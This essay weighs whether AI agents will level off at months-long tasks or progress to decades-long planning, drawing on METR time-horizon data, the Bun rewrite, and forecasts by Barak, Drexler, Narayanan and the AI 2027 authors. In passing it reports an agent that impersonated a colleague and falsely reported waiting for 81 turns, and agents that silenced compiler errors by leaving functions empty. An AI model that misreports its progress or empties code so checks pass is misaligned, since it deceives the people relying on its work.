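# Could AI Agents Level Off at Months-Long Tasks and Never Plan Across Decades?

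## What a ceiling on AI agents would mean

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act. The program, called a harness or scaffold, turns some of the model's text into actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, passes the results back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task ends or the budget runs out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model and harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses the word for only the model and its prompting, and points out that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. Since the question here is what the model and harness can do together, "agent" below means both.

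Within a few years, AI agents have gone from tasks that take a person minutes to tasks that take many hours. Some people expect this growth to continue until agents can do, cheaply and in days, work that would take a person a month or three months, and then to stop, leaving decades-long planning to humans. Others see no barrier between three months and a decade that would stop progress. Whether the first group is right depends a good deal on what it means for a task to be "long".

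### Three kinds of length

*Task length* is the working time a skilled human needs for a task. A work month is about 167 hours, a quarter about 500 and a year about 2,000. *Run time* is the calendar time an agent takes to do the task. *Planning span* is how far into the future a planner must foresee and steer the consequences of a plan.

Moving a large program from one programming language to another has a task length of years. Agents may need only days of run time, and the planning span is also short, because the job is finished once the new program behaves like the old one. A few government officials could write a recommendation for a harbor site in a month or two, and an agent could perhaps draft it in an afternoon. But the planning span is fifty years however fast the drafting is, because the harbor will stand that long and whether the site was a good one depends on trade, coastlines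 and politics over all of that time.

People often confuse task length with run time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of task length. The FAQ for its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run can also be a bad sign, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, as Wang and colleagues note. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It renamed its own account after that colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

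METR also does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

### Three work years in eleven days

The rewrite of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, is an unusually well-documented case of a long task with a short run time. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the release of memory themselves, and many of Bun's crashes came from memory that the program released twice or too early. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all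 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the task length was about 6,000 hours, while the run time was 264 hours, counting nights.

Sumner began by talking with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for about three hours about how patterns in one language map onto the other, which Claude wrote up as a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded that in a table. He tried the procedure on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. In all, he ran about 50 agent workflows. In the basic loop, one agent did a piece of the work, two reviewers looked for faults, and another agent applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once.

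The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation alone took about two days, and that nothing worked at that point. Untangling circular dependencies in the code exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. The agents fixed those errors, got Bun's basic commands to run, and then worked through the failing tests.

One engineer, Sumner, spent most of the 11 days supervising the agents. When agents working in parallel began to interfere with one another's files, he banned the commands responsible. When they got rid of compiler errors by leaving functions empty, he changed the reviewers' instructions. He merged the new code once it passed Bun's full test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each operating system. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices, or $55,000 per work year replaced, not counting Sumner's time. The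 new code caused 19 known regressions, which the team has fixed.

The figure of one work year per engineer is an estimate, since nobody timed three engineers doing the same job. Sumner also has an interest in the result, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. It is easier to confirm that the result runs. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about such tools, searched his own copy of Anthropic's coding program and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

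By METR's rule, this was only partly a 6,000-hour task. Translating 1,448 files one by one is fairly close to the thousand mathematics problems. Breaking up the circular dependencies and getting the last tests to pass is much closer to METR's idea of a long task. The longest connected stretch of work was therefore shorter than 6,000 hours, but nobody has measured by how much. The agents also had an exact description of the right result, because they had the old program and its tests. Sumner chose Rust, decided to convert everything at once, and judged that the code was fit to merge.

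Until very recently, he writes, the choice of language was a one-way decision for a project like Bun. He chose Zig in 2021 and would have had to keep it. An 11-day rewrite makes that choice reversible, so it needs less foresight. Cheap labor can therefore reduce how far ahead some decisions must be planned, even if no agent has become better at planning. It won't help much with the harbor, where the cost of a mistake is in concrete and land.

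### How a time horizon comes out of a test

An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, 50% unless another rate is given. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on the measure, uses 170 tasks, nearly all related to software. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. A longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals spent a total of 2,529 hours attempting most of the tasks, and a task's length was set at the geometric mean of its successful completion times. Co-author David Rein explains in an interview (Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that a few very slow people would dominate an ordinary average.

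Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every run as a success or a failure. To these results they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task length, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each agent. When $t = h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

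Suppose an agent has $h$ = 4 hours and $\beta$ = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that every doubling of task length takes 0.6 off the quantity inside $\sigma$. The predicted success rate is then:

| Task length | Quantity inside σ | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

For an 80% chance of success, the quantity has to be about 1.39, which it reaches at 48 minutes, 2.3 doublings below four hours. An 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% horizon because success rates fall as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for the agents they tested. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar slope for real work inside the company. In October 2026, agents there completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take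 a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters a great deal for claims that agents "can do" a quarter's work. Nobody has checked whether the ratio of four to six holds for tasks that long. If it does, an agent with a 50% horizon of 500 hours, about a quarter's work, would reach 80% success only on tasks of two or three work weeks. To finish quarter-long tasks 80% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of 2,000 to 3,000 hours, which is a work year or more.

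The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer who can easily check the result may run a failed job again, but for many jobs the second attempt will also fail.

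METR measures human time on a task using newcomers, who get the same instructions as the agent and have little prior knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of some of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. Sumner's three engineers know Bun thoroughly, so his work year isn't directly comparable to METR's hours, and newcomers would take even longer to do the Bun port.

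Planning span does not appear in the formula. Filan raised a related worry with Rein, that solving a separable differential equation is plainly harder than multiplying two-digit numbers but may take no longer for people who know how. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something like the number of actions a task requires. That is reasonable, but the harbor recommendation might involve few actions and so score as a short task. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) calls speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained while most months-long human work requires collaboration.

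There was also little data on the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only 5 of them. By May, it was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

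### The ceiling regime and the transit

The literature has no settled name for the state that the first group of observers expects. The definition that follows is new, and its thresholds are a matter of judgment. A *ceiling regime* is a state of affairs that meets three conditions:

1. Agents do tasks of up to about a quarter for clearly less than the cost of human labor, across ordinary professional work and not only where a program can check the result.
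2. Agents fail at projects of decades, including projects of a kind that capable people and institutions sometimes carry through.
3. Both of these remain true for about ten years, although companies keep investing heavily in getting past them.

The contrary case is a *transit*: agents reach the same state and pass through it on the way to longer tasks.

The ten-year period matters because a standstill of a year or two could be an ordinary delay, such as a shortage of chips or one failed generation of models. A project that would take one person twenty years is 40,000 hours long, a little over six doublings from a quarter's work. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months for METR's chart before the November update. At those rates, that growth would take between two and four years, so a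 ten-year standstill would be well outside anything the trend allows.

The Bun port did not break the ceiling, even though it amounted to three years of work, or twelve quarters. As explained above, an engineer steered it, the work was easy to divide, and a test suite could check whether the result was correct. It is also a single success, and a horizon is measured by a success rate across many tasks. But the port does rule out a ceiling based only on the quantity of human labor. A lasting ceiling would have to come from the way the parts of long work depend on each other, from judgments that no test can settle, or from the planning span.

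The second condition is hard to test because nobody can watch an agent fail at a thirty-year project within ten years. The evidence has to come from projects of one to five years, forecasts that have already come due, and reasoning about what extra difficulties come with planning across decades. All of these leave room for dispute.

### Inability and restraint

The ceiling discussed so far is one of ability, where someone gives an agent the project and it fails. People might also decide not to hand such projects over. A legislature could require that humans make certain long-term decisions, a company could hold back its strongest models, or the owners of a harbor could prefer to answer for it themselves. The two situations look much alike from outside because in both, agents do the quarter's work and humans do the planning. But lifting a restriction would change little if agents lacked the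 ability to plan that far ahead. A chosen ceiling lasts only as long as everyone able to break it holds back, and wanting restraint does not guarantee it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace, after the company's chief executive had called for the technology to slow down. METR itself calls the estimate very uncertain.

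## The case for a lasting ceiling

Of the writers who come closest to predicting a lasting ceiling, some argue that AI will bring much smaller gains in decades-long planning than in engineering, and others that people will keep the big decisions for themselves. None of them says that machines could never plan across decades, so anyone arguing for a lasting inability has to assemble the case from parts of their work.

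### An AI engineer and an AI chief executive

The fullest argument comes from a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They wrote it to counter the fear that AI systems with long-term goals would take control from humans. They grant, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a system able to carry out strategies over years, but they deny that it would have a decisive edge over people with good AI tools. They also warn that they phrase their claims more confidently than they hold them.

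Barak and Edelman distinguish work that can "be evaluated on its own merits" from work that cannot. Software, scientific papers and bridge designs can be evaluated this way. Engineers, for example, have standard ways to check a bridge's stability before anyone builds it. But nobody can confidently judge a strategy to maximize a company's value over ten years until the company has tried it. This distinction has little to do with how long the work takes. Designing a large bridge may take many work years and still count as short-term work, as would the Bun port, at three work years. The harbor recommendation is much quicker to write but would count as long-term work. So if Barak and Edelman are right, the limit is on how far ahead agents can plan, and three months of labor is not a special threshold.

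Barak and Edelman first argue that forecasting skill helps less the further ahead one looks. Elaborate weather models easily beat simple rules over a few days, but over longer periods the best forecast drifts towards the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. They expect companies and countries to behave in much the same way, because so many people, each hard to predict, affect the outcome. They cite advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and those that no method can answer, and to focus on the ones in between, where effort helps most.

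Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and economists 1.0, while mayors averaged 0.6 and the heads of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85. Yet those executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

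That is weak evidence. Boards also choose executives for other qualities, such as judgment of people, and any added requirement lowers the average test score of those chosen, even if a higher score always helps. In the same data, chief executives' average score rises with firm size, from 0.4 standard deviations at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 and then 0.85 at larger firms. We also can't infer much from differences among Swedish men about a system whose abilities lie far outside the human range. The argument's comparison with weather is stronger.

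Quick feedback comes next. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the behavior that scored well, so some attempts have to score. Suppose the score arrives only after $H$ steps, and at every step there is a chance $q$ of an action that leads to a dead end. The share of attempts that reach the end is then

$$(1-q)^H.$$

With $q$ at 1%, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 gets through 1,000. This affects game-playing programs less because the rules allow few moves and the program can return to an earlier position to try another one. Real projects can't be rewound this way. Sumner, for example, can't return to 2021 and choose Rust for Bun. The formula applies when dead ends are final and there is no partial credit along the way, so training loses less of the signal if the model can recover from dead ends or earn partial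 credit. Barak and Edelman say only that the signal "may" shrink like this.

They doubt that a system could make up for it by learning on the job, because work provides so little experience compared with training. By their estimate, a worker takes in about ten pages a day, or 2 million tokens (word fragments) a year. At that rate, a worker would need 500,000 years to take in the trillion tokens they expect a future model to train on. (They write 5 million, which seems to be a slip.) They conclude that training will set many of a system's fundamental abilities before anyone puts it to work.

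They then argue that short-horizon systems will supply most of AI's benefits. Companies can train and grade such systems on the work itself, and engineers may be able to take useful parts out of a long-horizon system without its long-term goals. Their example is the chess program Stockfish. It borrowed ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and later beat programs trained the way AlphaZero was. They also note that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates can learn it. A strategy that a machine discovers might likewise be simple enough for a person to check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did not find this part of the essay persuasive.

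The argument leads to a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to win market share, and the human boss could understand that reasoning and later check whether it was right. An AI chief executive would have an advantage only if it followed strategies that nobody could explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works because of thousands of possible continuations. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games. They also doubt that boards would follow such a strategy blindly, when people can't even agree on how good human chief executives are.

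Most of these claims concern AI's advantage over humans and would hold even for the best possible planner. If nobody can see thirty years ahead, a perfect planner can't either, and people with good tools would be at little disadvantage against it. The training argument concerns ability, since it gives a reason why a system might never learn to plan over long periods at all. Barak and Edelman's claim that performance may depend, by fixed laws, on data and computing power also concerns ability. They say outright that they do not think long-term planning by AI is impossible. They expect an AI chief executive's advantage to be "much more muted, if any", which still leaves it at least level with the human.

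### Keeping the decisions in human hands

A machine that planned no better than a chief executive might still be far cheaper, and a board could use it for that reason. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), an earlier technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines whether people would hand over strategy. Eric Drexler pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. One of these services is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover almost anything without a single agent in charge.

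On this view, very large projects would be broken into parts. Drexler's example is cancer research. Developing even one diagnostic test or treatment takes many separate skills, and the research also requires decisions about which proposals to fund, how to manage projects and what to allow in trials on patients. He finds it hard to imagine a developer training one system on all of this as a single task. Specialized systems would do the parts, while researchers, regulators and patients kept their say over the whole project.

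Drexler separates tactical from strategic decisions. Missile guidance and financial trading reward speed, so competition will push people to let machines act directly. Strategy is slower, and people often disagree about its goals. He reasons that a system able to make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, so a human who picks one gives up little. American nuclear strategy provides for a response within minutes, but military planners have revised it over decades. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

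Drexler assumes that AI can give better strategic advice than any human, whereas a ceiling regime requires that AI lack this ability. But he adds a reason why restraint might last, which is that people would give up very little by it. That depends on the options being few and clear enough for a person to choose well among them. An official who cannot tell a good fifty-year harbor plan from a bad one may approve whatever the system lists first. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a restatement written after the arrival of large language models, still describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

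Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge, but they expect machines to contribute less to strategy than Drexler expects. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that many real-world problems contain an "irreducible error", a part of the outcome that no method can foresee, and that humans are already close to the limit on some of those problems. Their testable prediction is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

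They expect a growing share of human work to consist of saying exactly what an AI system should do and watching how it does it. Factory workers went through a similar change when machines took over manual labor. Companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but that makes the work harder to follow and mistakes harder to catch. Their argument is that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. This commercial reason for restraint gets weaker as agents become more reliable.

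Narayanan and Kapoor also think that even very capable AI will change the economy slowly. Electric power brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganized work around it. If AI follows the same course, companies could keep giving agents month-long jobs years after the agents can do longer ones. Outside observers could easily mistake this for a limit on the agents' ability.

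### What has changed since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified and partly softened their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe the core of their thesis as an account of how AI affects society, separate from any particular forecast, and call it "a very weak claim". Someone could therefore accept the core thesis and still expect agents to handle decade-long tasks.

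The softening concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. In the original essay, the two thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than in a sudden break, and that their argument about slow effects would hold however fast AI methods advanced. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still held that no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview the same year, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he again said that the large effects of AI were decades away, "not months or years".

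*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026), the latest statement found, announces a nonprofit that will study, among other things, the prospects of recursive self-improvement. It keeps the central thesis that human and organizational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace of social change. None of these statements predicts that agents will stop at any particular task length.

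### Four barriers that could hold agents back

Between them, these writers point to four possible causes of a lasting ceiling of ability.

| Barrier | What it would limit | Where growth would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Failure during long runs | Task length | Where the failure rate stops falling |
| Late feedback in training | Judgment tasks with slow results | Where results come too late, or too rarely, to train on |
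| An unpredictable world | Planning span | Where no forecast beats a simple rule |
| Limited resources | Progress of every kind | Wherever agents are when computing power runs short |

**Failure during long runs.** Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap," in which systems that can do a task often can't do it dependably enough for anyone to rely on them. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar loop of practice and improvement because safety limited how fast each round could grow. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call the gap a major barrier to useful agents. They have kept working on it, and in *At a glance* they list a February 2026 paper that measures it.

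A simple model gives the barrier a number. Let $\lambda$ be the failure rate, here the chance per hour of task length that an agent makes an error it does not recover from, and assume that it stays the same throughout a task. The chance of finishing a task of length $t$, and the 50% time horizon $h$, are then

$$p = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.69}{\lambda}.$$

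An agent with a horizon of one quarter (500 work hours) would make one such error about every 720 hours. To reach a horizon of twenty work years (40,000 hours), it could make only one about every 58,000 hours, a rate 80 times lower. If developers could not get the rate below one in 720 hours, horizons would level off at a quarter. The model doesn't explain why progress would stop there rather than at a week or a year. It also measures hours of work, so it has little bearing on planning span.

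**Late feedback in training.** Barak and Edelman make this argument alongside their one about dead ends, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of it. Advancing knowledge in medicine or economic policy probably requires experiments on people and organizations, and societies will not let AI developers run as many of these as they want. Much of what organizations know is also unwritten, so a system would have to learn it separately in each one.

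If this is the main obstacle, agents should do far better on checkable tasks than on judgment tasks of the same length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* fits that pattern. It predicts that by the end of 2026 agents will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A ceiling at about three months of work would then apply only to certain kinds of tasks. However, agents may succeed at the longest software tasks for another reason. A commenter on the forum copy of the post argued that they do so mainly because such tasks are easy to split up and delegate.

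Training on checkable tasks may not carry over well to other tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that a senior staff member at an AI company had seen such carry-over as one path to very rapid progress. He now considered it "basically ruled out" and expected human-level AI later than before. This is one unnamed person's opinion, reported second-hand, but it shows that somebody inside the industry takes the barrier seriously.

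Late feedback is also the most natural explanation for a ceiling near three months. A developer that releases new models several times a year can train on results that arrive within days or weeks. Results that take five years can only help a much later model, and there are few of them. But the limit would be on feedback delay in calendar time, not on the amount of work in a task. An agent might do three months' work overnight and have it scored by morning, while a one-hour decision about a harbor stays unscored for decades. Agents could therefore handle tasks containing far more than three months' work and still have had almost no practice at decisions whose results take decades to arrive.

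**An unpredictable world.** Barak and Edelman's claim about forecasting and Narayanan and Kapoor's irreducible error both concern limits on prediction. The strictest form of the argument comes from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow quickly. *The Power of Intelligence* explains that even someone who knows the exact laws of motion can predict such a system only for a short time, because every measurement is slightly off and the error grows until the forecast is useless. A better computer may extend that time a little.

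On this account, the limit varies by subject. It is days to weeks for the weather, and perhaps far longer for the size of a population whose members are mostly already born. It applies only to how far ahead agents can plan, so they could take on ever larger jobs like the Bun port without reaching it. There is dispute over whether it limits planning as tightly as it limits prediction. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objects that an agent can also steer events towards the outcome it wants.

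**Limited resources.** Barak and Edelman suggest that the performance of AI systems may follow scaling laws, which are regular relations between a system's performance and the data and computing power that went into it. If scale matters far more than better algorithms, they say, a system that rewrites its own code would get diminishing returns unless it also got more hardware. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention limits of computing and cost, including for methods that use more computing on each answer.

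This barrier would slow progress on easy and hard tasks at the same time, whenever investment or electricity stopped keeping up. Agents would level off at whatever task length they had reached by then, which could as easily be a week or five years as three months. More chips or a more efficient method would restart progress, so a ten-year standstill requires that neither appears.

### Who would plan better behind each barrier

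If limited resources stopped progress while humans were still ahead, agents could keep failing at projects that people complete. The human lead would then result only from when progress stopped, and it would shrink as computing became cheaper.

People could also stay ahead if agents fail during long runs, provided that people notice and fix mistakes that agents let pass. People would then be better at finishing long projects, but that would not mean they could see further ahead. No single person works 40,000 hours without a serious error either. Institutions manage long projects with written records, audits and fresh staff. Agents can also use records and audits, and they can use new copies of themselves in place of fresh staff.

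The argument from late feedback is harder to judge because humans get late feedback too. An official who spends a career choosing harbor sites will see few of them prove right or wrong. People stay ahead only if they learn more than a machine does from a handful of cases, or if they know things that never get written down. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people in organizations have such unwritten knowledge. However, a model can read the records of far more harbors than any official has time to read.

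An unpredictable world limits humans and agents equally, so agents would fail only where people fail too, and the second condition of a ceiling regime would not hold. If neither an agent nor a port authority can foresee trade fifty years out, the agent's recommendation is as good as the officials' and costs a fraction as much. The officials might still insist on choosing the site, because they answer to the public for it, but they could no longer claim to be better at choosing.

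## The case that no barrier is visible

Some people expect agents to progress from months-long tasks to decades-long ones. Their view only requires that nothing permanently stops agents in between, even if decades-long projects are hard. They argue first that if the length of task agents can complete keeps doubling, it will take fewer than seven doublings to get from three months to twenty years.

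### Six doublings from a quarter to twenty years

Twenty work years come to 40,000 hours, which is 80 times the 500 hours in a quarter. The number of doublings between the two is

$$n = \log_2 \frac{40{,}000}{500} = \log_2 80 \approx 6.3.$$

An 80-fold increase takes about 25 months if the horizon doubles every four months. It takes about 44 months if the horizon doubles every seven, the average that Kwa and colleagues found for the years since 2019. Agents' horizons have already grown 80-fold, from five minutes to six hours and 40 minutes.

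A 500-hour task is about three months of full-time work for a person, and nothing about that length makes it a natural limit for a language model. Companies report earnings every quarter, which doesn't make tasks of that length harder for a model. Model release schedules limit how long developers can wait for feedback, but not how much work a task contains.

This calculation assumes that the doubling time will hold over a range nobody has measured, and it counts time only from when agents reach a 500-hour horizon. The figures also come almost entirely from software tasks and describe a 50% success rate. If 80% horizons stay four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, agents will need another 2 to 2.6 doublings before they finish such projects 80% of the time. That adds 8 to 10 months at the faster pace and 14 to 18 at the slower one.

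More importantly, the calculation covers only how long tasks are, not how far ahead they require planning. Twenty engineers working together for one year put in 40,000 hours and need to plan perhaps a year or two ahead. One person working alone for twenty years puts in the same hours but has to guess in the first year what will still matter in the twentieth. An agent could become very good at the engineers' project and remain poor at the solo one. It can write the harbor recommendation long before its time horizon reaches twenty years, and six more doublings of that horizon may not make the recommendation any wiser.

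Trends can also end where nobody saw a barrier, and agents could level off for economic reasons alone. Barak and Edelman raise this possibility in the discussion beneath their essay. If training over longer periods becomes more and more expensive and brings smaller and smaller gains, developers will stop extending it where it no longer pays. In the essay itself, they describe a "sweet spot" at a "not-too-long horizon".

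How severe would such a slowdown have to be? Suppose the first doubling takes $T$ months and each one after it takes $g$ times as long as the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

$$T\,\frac{g^{\,n}-1}{g-1}$$

months in total. For the 6.3 doublings from a quarter to twenty work years, this gives:

| Each doubling, compared with the last | First takes 4 months | First takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
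| 10% shorter | 19 months | 34 months |
| The same | 25 months | 44 months |
| 10% longer | 33 months | 58 months |
| 60% longer | about 10 years | about 18 years |

A mild slowdown therefore changes little. Unless progress stops entirely, keeping agents short of twenty work years for a decade would require each doubling to take about 60% longer than the last, or a little under 40% longer if the first doubling takes seven months. That is possible, but it's a much stronger claim than "progress will slow down".

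### If each doubling is easier than the last

Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he leads, have argued that doublings get easier as tasks get longer. The top row of the table shows the mildest form of this idea. It plays a large part in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, their month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human.

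When $g$ is below 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Starting from a horizon $h_0$, the horizon after $t$ months is

$$h(t) = h_0\left(1-\frac{(1-g)\,t}{T}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln g}.$$

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at $t = T/(1-g)$. With $T$ at four months and $g$ at 0.9, this happens after 40 months. An infinite horizon means only that task length alone no longer brings an agent's success rate below one half. On this model, agents would pass task lengths of three months, a decade and a century in quick succession.

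One reason the group gives for expecting doublings to get easier is that a person who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year project, whereas going from an hour's work to a day's requires learning to plan, keep notes and notice when something has gone wrong. The arithmetic of errors could also make doublings easier. Suppose an agent makes a mistake about every seven hours of task length and recovers from 99% of its mistakes. It makes an error it can't recover from about once in 720 hours, which gives it a horizon of about 500 hours. If it recovers from 99.5%, the horizon doubles, and at 99.75% it doubles again. Each doubling takes half as many percentage points as the one before, so going from a quarter of a work year to twenty work years takes less than one point. If the agent's recovery rate rose by a steady number of points a year, it would reach 100% at a definite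 date, and the horizon would then be infinite.

But there is little reason to expect steady gains in percentage points, because the mistakes that remain are usually the strangest and hardest to catch. If cutting the rate of missed mistakes from 0.5% to 0.25% takes as long as cutting it from 1% to 0.5%, the horizon grows at a steady exponential rate. If it takes longer, growth slows. So the mechanism makes acceleration possible but doesn't guarantee it.

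The most thorough criticism of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025). Much of it concerns the accelerating curve, which titotal considered poorly justified and a poor match for past data. Such a curve implies that earlier doublings took longer. If doublings now take four months and each is 10% shorter than the last, then ten doublings ago a doubling took about eleven and a half months. But a single change of pace, from a new training method for instance, can also make recent doublings shorter than old ones, and it would give no reason to expect the next doubling to be shorter still.

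Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland accepted that titotal had found some mistakes, promised to fix most of them and paid a $500 bounty, but they denied that the mistakes overturned their main conclusion. They also said that publishing a flawed model is worthwhile because it lets others see where a forecast comes from and improve on it. Lifland had originally given a 45% probability to faster-than-exponential growth, before counting any help from AI in AI research. Most of titotal's critique predates the revised model Lifland released in June 2025, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

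Other readers disagreed about how much this mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to how closely a model's curves must fit old data, and concludes that titotal sometimes asked for too close a fit. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees with titotal about the curve. It describes an earlier run of the group's simulation in which the probability of faster-than-exponential growth was set to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

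The group later replaced the model with a bigger one, but its forecast still depends heavily on the assumption. The new model has 33 parameters, according to METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), while METR's alternative has 8. One of the 33, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether doublings get easier or harder. According to the note, changing it alone could move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049.

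That sensitivity is the best reason not to rely on acceleration when arguing that agents will progress from quarter-long to twenty-year tasks. But it affects the estimated time for that progress less than it affects the date of some far-off milestone. In the table, making each doubling 10% shorter than the last saves only six to ten months compared with a constant doubling time. Someone who rejected the AI Futures Project's curve entirely would still expect agents to reach twenty-year tasks from quarter-long ones in two to four years if the present pace held.

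Their milestone, an automated coder, also has limited bearing on planning. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That update moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. It also explains that the original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (roughly, computing power multiplied by improvements in algorithms) an automated coder would require. A company could have such a coder in 2028 and still leave every ten-year decision to people, perhaps because the coder would make them badly.

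### Projects that people already carry through

Humans complete projects that last for decades. Engineers have kept space probes working for more than forty years, and governments have planned and built water systems that took longer than a career to finish. So no law of nature forbids the ability. This conclusion is weak by itself, because it leaves open whether current training methods will produce that ability in AI models, or how soon.

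An engineer who plans a harbor to last fifty years has never watched one of her own harbors for that long. She has learned from shorter jobs, from older colleagues and from reading about harbors that silted up. So planning as well as humans do can't require practice on hundreds of completed fifty-year projects, and the formula in which the training signal shrinks to nothing over many steps can't describe the only way to learn it.

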